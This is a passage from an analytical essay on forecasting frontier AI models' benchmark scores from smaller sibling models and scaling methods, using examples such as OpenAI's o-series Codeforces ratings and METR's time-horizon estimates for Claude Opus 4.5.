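The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training ended. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

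This was a narrower success than forecasting a benchmark score. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to problems that a model rarely solves. Suppose model A solves one problem 90% of the time and a second problem 10% of the time, while model B solves both half the time. Both average 50%, but on OpenAI's measure model A scores the same as a model that solves both problems 30% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of this measure therefore wouldn't have determined GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%. The method also needs problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast abilities that the small models lack entirely.

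OpenAI also reported a task on which smaller models' results were misleading about GPT-4. Each question in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and its outcome, and the model has to judge whether the person was right to take the bet. The correct answer depends on the odds at the time, but a model can go wrong by relying on the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse, but it did better.

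A benchmark score may not improve smoothly even when the loss falls smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, and spreads the rest over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 30% and the same wrong answer 35%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the right answer, but it gets the question wrong if the test counts the most likely option as the model's choice. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers.

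### The BIG-bench study

Ye, Fu and colleagues tried to forecast scores without knowing the loss or the training compute in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities* (2023). They used BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers, from arithmetic to guessing films from emoji. After filtering, they had 56,143 results for 51 models from six families: GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher and three variants of Google's BIG-G.

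Their predictor estimated each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained it on most of the results and tested it on a random selection of the rest. The best versions, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees, had a typical error below 0.05 and explained more than 95% of the variation in scores.

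That test was fairly easy because the predictor could be given a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples and only have to estimate the score with two. In a harder test, the researchers hid all of certain model families' results on certain tasks. The predictor still had those families' results on other tasks, as a developer might after running a few benchmarks on a new model. The share of variation it explained fell to 86%. The unexplained share almost tripled, which would make the typical error about two thirds larger if the scores were equally spread out in both tests (arithmetic).

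Larger models were harder to predict. When the researchers sorted the models into four groups by size and gave the predictor the same number of training examples from each, its accuracy fell as size increased. In a test close to estimating an unreleased large sibling, they hid all results for the largest GPT-3 or the largest PaLM and trained the predictor on everything else. The predictor did poorly on this test, although it did well when extrapolating to a larger number of worked examples. Its accuracy improved when the researchers gave it a tenth of the hidden model's results.

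When the predictor was badly wrong, its forecasts were often too high. In several cases it predicted that a family would suddenly gain an ability at some size, but the real scores didn't jump. Ye and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the predictor had probably learned this pattern from other families or related tasks and applied it where it didn't hold.

The way the researchers chose their examples also favours overestimates. They looked at cases where the predictor had a low R², a measure that compares its errors with the variation in the true scores. If a family scores 1% or 2% at every size, the true scores hardly vary, and any overestimate produces a very low R². Scores can't fall below zero, so an underestimate of the same size is impossible. The examples therefore show that overestimation happens, but not how much more common it is than underestimation.

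A sibling estimate can be too high for a similar reason. Suppose a small sibling jumps from 5% to 60% on a task where the old large model already scored 65%. Adding the small model's gain in log-odds to the old large model's score gives an estimate of 98% for the new large model. But the large model may have made its jump a generation earlier, in which case the small one is only catching up.

### Sloth: hidden skills and shared slopes

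Developers of open models often publish the number of training tokens (the words and parts of words a model learns from) as well as the number of parameters. *Sloth*, short for "Skills Scaling Laws" (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), used both numbers to predict how a family's larger models would do on 12 benchmarks. Its data covered 30 families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5.

Earlier researchers had either fitted one curve to all families or fitted a separate curve to each. A single curve doesn't account for some developers getting more out of the same compute. Separate curves do, but many families have only three to five models, which is too few to fit a curve reliably. Sloth uses the same values for some of the numbers in its formula across all families and fits the others separately for each family.

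It starts by assuming that a few hidden skills determine how well a model does on all the benchmarks. For family i and skill k, the skill level is

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s × log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The three β values, or slopes, are the same for every family, so models from all families help to estimate them. Each family has its own α, a starting level that absorbs whatever the formula leaves out, such as the quality of the data and the post-training. With the slopes in hand, the researchers can estimate α from a single model, which may be the smallest in the family.

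The next step turns skills into scores. For each benchmark, Sloth adds up the skills with different weights, adds a constant, and calls the total η. An S-shaped curve σ then converts η into a score:

score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(η)

Here γ is the score from random guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. In the basic version, σ is the standard logistic curve, so η is the log-odds of success measured from the guessing level. In the more flexible version, a small neural network learns the curve's shape from the data.

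Sloth tests its method by predicting the larger models in a family using data on only the smallest model from that family. On the older of its two leaderboards, the flexible version with three skills had an average error of 1.3 points for one family and 9.5 for another. For Yi 1.5, a single curve for all families, based only on compute, was off by 11.0 points on average. Using the smallest model to give the family its own starting level cut the error to 2.3 points, and Sloth cut it to 1.7. But for another family, adding a starting level this way raised the compute-based curve's error from 2.6 points to 5.1.

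The researchers also ran a test in which they revealed the scores of each family's two smallest models. This allowed a separate slope to be estimated for each family, but doing so sometimes made predictions worse. For one family, a compute-based curve with its own slope was off by 20.3 points on average, while a basic version of Sloth with four skills and shared slopes was off by 5.7. Two models gave too little information about how quickly that family improved with size, and other families' results were a better guide.

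### Equal gains, measured in skill

Sloth's family-specific starting level looks like the assumption behind the sibling estimate, that both sizes gain equally from one generation to the next. To check this, treat an old and a new generation as two families with models of the same sizes, and subtract one skill formula from the other:

gain at size s = (α_new − α_old) + (β_2 + β_3 log s) × log(t_new / t_old)

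If both generations train on the same number of tokens, the last logarithm is zero, leaving only the difference between the two starting levels. That difference doesn't depend on s, so every size gains the same amount of skill, and η, a weighted sum of skills, also rises equally. In the basic version, this is the sibling estimate in log-odds with a correction for guessing, so the gains in percentage points can still differ between sizes.

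Developers often train a new generation on more data, however, and then the gains in skill differ by size too. If both siblings in a generation train on the same number of tokens, the large sibling's gain exceeds the small one's by

β_3 × log(s_large / s_small) × log(t_new / t_old)

A positive β_3 means extra data helps large models more, so the sibling estimate is too low. For example, suppose making a model ten times larger added 1 unit of skill in the old generation and adds 1.2 in the new one. A large sibling ten times the size of the small one would then gain 0.2 units more than the small one did. Maia Polo and colleagues report some evidence that extra data helps large models more, using MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Scores barely rise with size in the Pythia family, which had relatively little training data, but rise steeply in Qwen 2, which had much more. The researchers note that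 the pattern doesn't always hold.

The slopes also differ between skills. One version of Sloth has three skills, which the researchers named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following after the benchmarks that depended on each. Reasoning depended mainly on parameter count and only a little on the amount of training data, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improved instruction following in every family they charted but had no consistent effect on reasoning. The gap between two siblings may therefore change on one kind of benchmark but not on another.

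Sloth's formula assumes that gains are equal, so its results can't prove that they are. The evidence comes from its prediction errors, which suggest that the assumption works well for some families and poorly for others.

### BenchPress and the value of a model's own scores

Outsiders can't apply Sloth to GPT-5 or Claude because those models' parameter and token counts are secret. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) avoid this problem in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* by using only benchmark scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

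BenchPress first converts percentages to log-odds and rescales each benchmark so that all have the same average and spread. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + offset of m + offset of b + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

The offsets capture how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms adjust for models that do unusually well or badly on certain kinds of benchmark. They use two hidden numbers for each model (the u values) and two for each benchmark (the v values). The researchers chose two because using more gave larger errors in their tests. In the completed table, they found one main factor that tracked general ability, much like the single score the ECI gives each model. A second factor separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

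The most relevant test for unreleased models imitates a new release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, roughly the year 2025. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

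The later figures look better than they should, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Every model in the test had more than 20 public scores. If a model has 21 scores and ten are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions. If a model has 40 scores and ten are revealed, about two thirds of the real predictions have errors larger than the median. The distortion is slight when only one score is revealed, so 9.20 is the most trustworthy of the three figures. The improvement is probably real, because in a separate test that counted only hidden scores, predictions were worse when BenchPress had fewer of a model's own results.

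Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a few scores from the new model help more than additional older models. The test on new releases clearly shows that the model's own scores help, since the errors shrank while the older models in the training data stayed the same. Other tests suggest that the value of older models depends on which ones are included. With three known scores for each new model, BenchPress did better after learning from fairly recent models than from only the oldest third. It did worse when the researchers removed models whose results closely resembled the target's.

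Removing all other models from the same developer made no clear difference to BenchPress's predictions. This matters for sibling estimates, which rely entirely on a developer's earlier models, but it doesn't show that family history is useless. On one of the two error measures, the p-value was 0.011, just above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. BenchPress also had half of the target model's known scores in that test, and family history may matter more when no scores are available.

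An observer who has several scores for the new large sibling should therefore probably rely on those more than on the small sibling's gains. One score is much less useful, because a median error of 9.20 points is larger than some of the gains an observer might want to predict, such as GPT-4.5's 7.3-point lead over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. If an unreleased model has no public scores, BenchPress cannot distinguish it from any other new model, but the observer can still make an estimate from the small sibling's gains.

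Some of the remaining error comes from the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and their table mixes results from many sources. Even a perfect method would therefore miss some scores by several points.

The BenchPress paper also compared its method with GPT-5.5, which was given the results of five similar models and asked to predict each missing score. GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when the names were hidden. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 on the same scores. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 reproduce results from its training data, and nobody has published such results for an unreleased model.

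### What outsiders don't know about closed models

Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's method for GPT-4 because they have neither the small experimental runs nor the compute figures. A commercial small sibling is a poor substitute for those runs. OpenAI trained its test models the same way as GPT-4, whereas a company may distil its small model from the large one, train it on different data or post-train it differently.

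The other formulas also need facts that the leading companies keep secret. The BIG-bench predictor needs the number of parameters, and Sloth needs both that and the number of training tokens. Even if the companies published these numbers, the numbers would describe recent models less completely than they described older ones. Neither formula has a term for reinforcement learning, which may account for much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5.

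*Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews an outsider's forecast of GPT-4's performance. The forecaster had to estimate the model's training compute and data, then used published scaling laws to calculate its loss. He or she assumed that benchmark scores rise linearly as loss falls and that OpenAI had made no major algorithmic advance. The forecaster predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, above the previous record of 75.2%.

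GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In log-odds, the forecast gain over GPT-3.5 was half the actual gain (arithmetic). The forecaster considered the predicted loss fairly accurate. If it was, most of the error came from converting the loss into a benchmark score, the same step that makes multiple-choice results hard to predict.

After the release, the forecaster also estimated that GPT-4 had 300 to 500 billion parameters. Other outside estimates go up to 1.8 trillion, about four to six times as many. In a formula like Sloth's, the predicted gap between two siblings depends on the ratio of their sizes. An outsider has to guess both sizes for a closed family, so the ratio could also be off by a factor of about four to six.

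## OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini on Codeforces

The sibling estimate needs no parameter counts, and OpenAI's early reasoning models are a good test of it because all four scores exist. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3 and o3-mini with a bar chart of Codeforces ratings, which Willison's *Live blog* (2024) copied down during the broadcast. o1-mini had a rating of 1650, o1 had 1891, o3-mini had 2073 at its high reasoning effort, and o3 had 2727. Nobody had to guess at o3's rating, since all the scores were on the same chart, but it is easy to work out what the guess would have been:

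1891 + (2073 − 1650) = 2314

This estimate is 413 points too low. o3-mini gained 423 points over o1-mini, while o3 gained 836 over o1. The gap between the full-size model and its mini version therefore grew from 241 points to 654.

An error of 413 points is large. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2314 has about a 10% chance of solving a problem rated 2700, while a contestant rated 2727 has a 54% chance.

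The result also depends on which o3-mini score goes into the sum, because the chart gave three (the last three columns are arithmetic).

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Rating | Gain over o1-mini | Estimate for o3 | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1697 | 47 | 1938 | 789 |
| Medium | 1997 | 347 | 2238 | 489 |
| High | 2073 | 423 | 2314 | 413 |

High effort gives the best estimate, but medium effort may be the fairer comparison with o1-mini. When it released o3-mini in January, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model took 7.7 seconds on average to respond at medium effort, while o1-mini took 10.16 seconds. At high effort, some of the 423-point gain probably comes from o3-mini thinking for longer than o1-mini did. If so, the estimate is accurate partly because the two models' settings were mismatched.

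### How OpenAI arrived at o3's rating

o3's rating came from an elaborate procedure, which OpenAI described two months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The paper gives an early version of o3 a rating of 2724, so the 2727 on the chart probably came from much the same procedure. OpenAI simulated 12 contests and allowed ten submissions per problem, counting the problem as solved if any of the ten passed all the tests. For o3, it generated 1,162 programs per problem and used a learned scoring function, a model trained to judge the quality of solutions, to choose which ones to submit.

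The paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs for each problem were correct, so readers can separate the effect of choosing well from the effect of having ten attempts. The 12 contests had 102 problems. With randomly chosen programs, o3 would have solved about 46 of them with one program per problem and about 62 with ten (arithmetic from the paper's figures). With ten programs picked by the scoring function, it solved 73. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random submissions would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first.

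OpenAI's paper describes this kind of selection for o3 and for the olympiad version of o1, but not for the ordinary o1. Filtering and selection added 407 points to the olympiad version's rating. If OpenAI used selection for o3 but not for o1, o1-mini or o3-mini, that difference could account for much of the 413 points by which the estimate fell short.

Running code may have helped too. The early o3 wrote programs, ran them and corrected them. For some hard problems, it also wrote a slow but simple solution and checked its fast solution against it. OpenAI says it had trained o1 to run code as well, but the December chart doesn't show which models could run code during the test.

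o3 probably also made larger real gains than o3-mini. In its announcement of the finished o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning by another order of magnitude, but it made no such claim about o3-mini. If only o3 received the full increase, the assumption of equal gains was false, and the estimate would have been too low even with identical test procedures.

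The older scores are uncertain as well. OpenAI's paper gives o1 a rating of 1673, 218 points below the December chart, and doesn't explain the difference. The two figures may come from different versions of o1 or from different contests. Using 1673 as the starting point lowers the sibling estimate for o3 to 2096.

Quan and colleagues independently measured o1-mini's rating at 1578, only 72 points below OpenAI's figure. But that is an average, and the rating varied widely by type of contest. Codeforces sorts contests into divisions, with Division 1 for the strongest participants and Division 4 for beginners. o1-mini's rating was 1906 in Division 3 and 1541 in Division 2, but only 1197 in contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2. OpenAI's paper used Division 1 and combined contests. OpenAI put that set together only after its models had done very well on a set made up mainly of Division 2 problems,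 so its earlier ratings may come from a different mix of contests.

### A projection of 400 points every three months

The philosopher Magnus Vinding's *Naive projection about o4 and beyond* extrapolates from the gain of roughly 400 points between o1-mini and o3-mini at equal computing cost. People at OpenAI had said that o4 was already in training and that a training run took about three months. Vinding therefore projected another 400 points every three months for models that cost about as much to run as o1-mini. His projected ratings rose from about 2400 for o4 in March 2025 to 2800 for o5 in June and eventually 4400 for o9 in June 2026. He noted that only two people had ever reached 4000.

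Vinding meant this as a yardstick, not a firm forecast. With it, people could easily notice whether progress on Codeforces was slowing, keeping pace or speeding up. He also cited precedents for steady gains, including chess ratings and the chatbot leaderboard, where scores had risen about 20 points a month over the previous year.

Some of his evidence for the pace is weak. He lists two earlier jumps of about 400 points, from GPT-4o to o1-preview and from o1-preview to o1-mini. But OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini together in September 2024, so the second jump doesn't show improvement over time. It is a difference between two models of the same generation, and the smaller one had the higher rating.

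Vinding also estimated the rating of a full-size o7. He added 700 points to the cheap o7's 3600, because o3 led o3-mini by about that much, and got about 4300. Using the gap between o1 and o1-mini instead would have added 241 points, for a total of about 3840. For a full o4, the same two gaps give about 3100 and 2640.

OpenAI released o4-mini on 16 April 2025 with a reported rating of 2719, which is 319 points above Vinding's figure for o4. Timing explains part of the difference, because o4-mini was released 117 days after the December presentation. At 400 points every three months, the projection would have risen about 513 points in that time, from o3-mini's 2073 at high effort to 2586. That leaves only 133 points of unexpected progress, and a change in the test could account for all of them.

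The later part of the projection can't be tested directly because OpenAI never released models under the names o5 to o9. In the o4-mini announcement, OpenAI said it was combining the reasoning of its o-series with its GPT models.

### What a terminal adds

Unlike o3-mini, o4-mini could use a terminal in the test, a tool for running commands and programs. A later chart from OpenAI marks o4-mini's 2719 and the released o3's 2706 as results with a tool, and o3-mini's 2073 as a result without one. A terminal helps because a model can try its program before submitting it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from humans of similar rating. o3-mini had 45 more programs that failed on the problem's sample inputs than the humans did, a mistake that is easy to catch by running the code.

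OpenAI hasn't published a Codeforces rating for o4-mini without a terminal, but it has published such ratings for two similar models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, that OpenAI trained with methods similar to o3's. OpenAI tested both on Codeforces problems at three effort levels, with and without a terminal. The last column is calculated from the others.

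| Effort and tools | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, no terminal | 1595 | 1366 | 229 |
| Low, terminal | 1653 | 1251 | 402 |
| Medium, no terminal | 2205 | 1998 | 207 |
| Medium, terminal | 2365 | 2064 | 301 |
| High, no terminal | 2463 | 2230 | 233 |
| High, terminal | 2622 | 2516 | 106 |

At high effort, the terminal added 159 points to the larger model and 286 to the smaller one, but at low effort it made the smaller model worse. Reasoning effort had a larger effect than the terminal. Without a terminal, going from low to high effort added about 865 points to each model, more than o3's gain over o1.

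Without the terminal, the size gap stayed between 207 and 233 points at every effort level, so a sibling estimate would still have worked if the effort level changed for both models. With the terminal, the gap ranged from 106 to 402 points for the same two models. An observer who applied this gap to another family could therefore shift the estimate by up to almost 300 points by choosing a different row.

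*LiveCodeBench Pro* tested o4-mini without tools. With one attempt per problem at medium effort, its rating was 1793. The rating rose with more attempts and levelled off at 2334 by the tenth attempt. That is close to Vinding's 2400 but 385 points below the rating OpenAI reported. *LiveCodeBench Pro* conjectures that tools and terminal access account for most of the remaining difference.

The conjecture probably overstates the effect of tools, because OpenAI ran o4-mini at high effort. With one attempt, *LiveCodeBench Pro* rated o4-mini 2116 at high effort, 323 points higher than at medium. The researchers didn't run ten attempts at high effort because each pass through the problems cost about $200 and the model sometimes reasoned for up to 100,000 tokens. The gpt-oss results suggest how the two changes combine. Going from medium effort without a terminal to high effort with one added 417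 points to the larger model's rating and 518 to the smaller's. Both gains exceed the 385 points to be explained, and the terminal accounted for about 160 to 290 points of them. Differences in the problems and the rating method may also have contributed.

At medium effort, ten attempts raised o4-mini's rating by 541 points, more than access to a terminal did. But without tools, it solved none of the problems rated above 3000, regardless of effort level or number of attempts. In OpenAI's simulated contests, the early o3 solved three of the 22 problems in that range.

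Some developers now publish scores both with and without tools. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports both for a small open model on 40 Codeforces contests, with Python as the tool and up to eight submissions allowed per problem. An observer can then at least choose two scores obtained with the same tool access.

### Estimates for a full o4

OpenAI never released a full-size model named o4. An observer in April 2025 who wanted to estimate its rating had all three scores:

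2706 + (2719 − 2073) = 3352

Of these ratings, only o3-mini's 2073 comes from a test without a terminal. The generation gain therefore includes the benefit of a terminal, and the estimate adds it to an o3 rating that already includes that benefit. This makes the estimate too high by however many points a terminal would have added to o3-mini's rating. If a terminal had helped o3-mini as much as it helped the gpt-oss models at high effort, the estimate would fall to between 3066 and 3193.

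That correction may be too large. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to decide when and how to use tools, and o3-mini may have used a terminal less well. Part of the extra points would then come from a real improvement between generations. But a full o4 might not have improved on o3 in this way, because o3 had already received the same training.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* provides another measure of the small sibling's gain, since it tested both o3-mini and o4-mini without tools and with one attempt. It gives o3-mini a rating of 1777 but doesn't state the reasoning effort next to the score. If o3-mini ran at high effort, o4-mini gained 339 points. If it ran at medium effort, the standard setting for o3-mini in ChatGPT, o4-mini gained only 16.

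| Basis for the small sibling's gain | Gain | Estimate for o4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ratings as published | 646 | 3352 |
| The same, less 159 points for the terminal | 487 | 3193 |
| The same, less 286 points for the terminal | 360 | 3066 |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro*, if o3-mini ran at high effort | 339 | 3045 |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro*, if o3-mini ran at medium effort | 16 | 2722 |

The five estimates of o4's rating range from 2722 to 3352, a gap of 630 points. At 3352, o4 would have had an 88% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and at 2722 it would have had a 17% chance. Three of the estimates are close together, between 3045 and 3193, but they all use the same rating for o3 and assume that the large model gains as much as the small one.

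The assumption of equal gains had failed a generation earlier, when o3 gained about twice as much as o3-mini. Doubling o4-mini's 646-point gain to correct for this would put o4 at 3998, about the level that only two people have reached. The doubling is hard to justify, because differences in test procedure may have caused much of o3's apparent advantage. No o4 rating exists to check this estimate against. A comparison of the same models' ECI scores depends less on the settings of one test.

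### Two FrontierMath results for one model

The problem with settings also arises in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned and mostly keeps private. OpenAI announced two scores on it for o3 and two for o3-mini. For each model, one score was 10% or lower and the other was 25% or higher.

o3-mini's higher score came from a run at high effort in which OpenAI prompted the model to use a Python tool. It solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. OpenAI called the figure provisional and noted that its chart showed results without tools. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini at high effort in its own software, the model solved 11%.

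*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the two figures and suggests that OpenAI may have got more out of the model by giving it more time to reason, tools and, in some experiments, several tries. Several tries can't explain the 32%, which is a first-attempt score, but extra reasoning time and tools are plausible explanations. In the high-scoring run, o3-mini reasoned at great length and often caught its own errors before settling on an answer. Ordinary users could not get this performance from the public model.

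Going from 11% to 32% multiplies the odds of success by 3.8, compared with a median of 3.1 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the benchmarks differ.

A made-up example shows the effect on a sibling estimate. Suppose an old small model scored 5% in a plain run and an old large model scored 10%. If the new small model scores 11%, applying the same proportional change in odds to the large model gives an estimate of about 21% for its successor. If the observer uses 32% instead of 11% for the new small model, the estimate rises to 50%.

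The same thing happens with published scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 39% for o3-mini with an open-source agent program called Agentless, about 49% in its main chart, and 61% with its own internal tools. o4-mini scored 68.1% and o3 69.1%. Adding o4-mini's gain over o3-mini, in log-odds, to o3's score gives estimates for a full o4 of 88%, 83% and 75% from the three o3-mini scores respectively. The 49% is probably the most comparable, because OpenAI used it in the same chart as the newer models' scores. Someone who saw only the 61%, which OpenAI also used in its comparison with GPT-4.5, would conclude that o4-mini had improved much less.

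### Whether the small models were siblings at all

The estimate for o3 also assumes that o1-mini was a smaller version of o1. Some observers suspect that it wasn't, and think OpenAI may have built it on a separate base model (the text predictor a company starts with before adding reasoning and other training), with its own selection of training data. If so, OpenAI may have improved o1-mini in ways that had little to do with how it improved o1.

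The evidence for this is indirect. o1-mini's Codeforces rating was 392 points above o1-preview's, which is odd for a smaller model unless it specialised in such problems. OpenAI also described o3-mini as optimised for science, mathematics and programming, and kept o1 as its model for broader general knowledge. But a small model can outscore a larger one even when their bases are related. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rated GPT-4.1 mini at 1006 and GPT-4.1 at 889, and neither is a reasoning model.

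Specialisation alone wouldn't distort the sibling estimate. If extra training on programming problems raised both o1-mini and o3-mini 300 points above a general model of their size, the 300 points would cancel out when the observer subtracted one rating from the other. The estimate is wrong when the amount of specialisation changes, or when the two lines improve at different speeds for other reasons. o3 gained twice as much as o3-mini, which fits that explanation, but it fits the explanations from tools, selection and training compute equally well.

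It is also risky to infer other abilities from a specialised small sibling's Codeforces result. OpenAI's expert testers preferred o3-mini's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time. Under the Elo formula, that is a 42-point lead, a tenth of the Codeforces gain, although points from such different contests aren't strictly comparable.

The contrast is sharper between o4-mini and o3. With tools, o4-mini's Codeforces rating is 13 points higher than o3's, so the new small model had caught up with the old large one on this measure. OpenAI (2025) reports in the models' system card that o3 correctly answered 49% of the factual questions in SimpleQA, while o4-mini correctly answered 20%. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. METR's time horizons for early versions of the models were closer, at about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for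 o4-mini. Someone who had seen only the Codeforces ratings would have had no reason to expect o4-mini to know so much less than o3.

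## Claude Opus 4.5 judged by the gains of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A sibling estimate can also help check whether a surprising measurement of the large model is plausible after its release. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. On 19 December, METR added it to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time. Claude Opus 4, released in May, had a horizon of 86 minutes, so the horizon had more than tripled in six months. On METR's long-run trend, it would have roughly doubled.

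In a statement included in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* on the forum LessWrong, METR gave a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit, and that it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. One commenter argued that people were reading too much into the result. Based on how fast the smaller Claude Sonnet had improved, the commenter thought 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic.

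The commenter already knew METR's figure, so this was a check on a result and not a forecast. Another LessWrong reader had made a real forecast before Opus 4.5 came out. If the ratio between the Opus and Sonnet horizons stayed the same, that reader wrote, an Opus 4.5 would match GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 137 minutes. METR's later table has 75 minutes for Sonnet 4 and 122 for Sonnet 4.5, which gives almost the same answer:

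86 × 122/75 = 140 minutes

METR's measurement was about twice as long.

### Months ahead of schedule

The commenter's estimate is higher than 140 minutes partly because it allows for time. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 130 days after Sonnet 4, but Opus 4.5 came 186 days after Opus 4. The commenter assumed that both sizes improved at the same rate, so Opus should have gained more in its longer interval. For horizons, the commenter worked with logarithms. The same sum without logarithms raises Sonnet's growth factor to a power:

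86 × (122/75)^(186/130) = 173 minutes

The commenter didn't state this figure, but it follows from METR's table and the release dates, and using it reproduces the commenter's other numbers. Starting from Claude Opus 4.1, released in August with a horizon of 114 minutes, also gives 173.

The commenter then calculated how far ahead of Sonnet's schedule Opus 4.5 was on several measures. For percentages and the ECI, the commenter assumed steady gains in points. If Sonnet gained one point a month and Opus 4.5 scored two points more than that rate predicts, Opus 4.5 would be two months ahead.

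| Measure | Scale | Opus 4.5 against Sonnet's rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Logarithmic | 4.5 months ahead |
| Share of METR's tasks solved | Linear | 2.4 months ahead |
| ECI | Linear | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, with a simple command-line agent | Linear | About a week behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Logarithmic | About a month behind |

The 50% horizon stands out from the other measures, so the commenter estimated a more typical value by extrapolating from 173 minutes at Sonnet's rate of improvement. Adding 1.3 months, the lead on the ECI, gives 200 minutes, and adding 2.4 months, the lead on the share of tasks solved, gives 226. The commenter's best guess was that Opus 4.5 was about one month ahead overall, which gives 193 minutes.

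These figures therefore rely on Opus 4.5's own results on other measures, which nobody had before its release. In October, an outsider could have estimated only 140 minutes, or 173 if they had guessed the release date correctly. Counting in months also exaggerates differences on any test where the smaller sibling barely improved. If Sonnet had gained one point in four months, two points gained by luck would put Opus eight months ahead.

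The 80% horizon seemed to support the commenter. On Sonnet's schedule it should have been 28 minutes, or 30 to 32 with the same extra months, and METR measured 27. But METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from one fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) warns that they aren't fully independent, and that doing better on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's success on long tasks may therefore have held down its 80% horizon while raising its 50% horizon.

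### A second measurement of Sonnet 4.5

The three earlier horizons behind the estimate are uncertain too. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 95% intervals on the old tasks are 38 to 132 minutes for Sonnet 4, 59 to 252 for Sonnet 4.5 and 44 to 144 for Opus 4. If the errors were independent, the simple estimate of 140 minutes could be off by a factor of about three either way, or roughly 45 to 430 minutes. The true range is probably narrower, because all three models attempted the same tasks and share some of the error.

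When METR reran the old tasks on different testing software, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Neither model's scores differed significantly between the old and new software, so both changes may be due to chance.

With the rerun's 164 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, the on-schedule estimate for Opus 4.5 rises from 173 minutes to 263, close to the 270 that METR measured with the same software. Adding the commenter's 1.3 and 2.4 months gives 334 and 409 minutes. Someone who applied the commenter's method to the rerun could have argued that METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was too low.

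The new calculation is also imperfect, because METR didn't rerun Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 and the results therefore come from two programs. Still, changing one uncertain input is enough to reverse the conclusion. A comment in the LessWrong discussion had already suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might be much better than METR's curve implied.

### New tasks and a corrected curve

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

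METR didn't test the two Sonnets on the new suite, so nobody can repeat the whole estimate with new data. It did retest Opus 4, whose horizon rose from 86 minutes to 101. Starting from 101 and keeping Sonnet's growth rate from the old suite raises the commenter's estimates from 200 and 226 minutes to 235 and 265. Both are still below 320, but the gap is slightly smaller than before.

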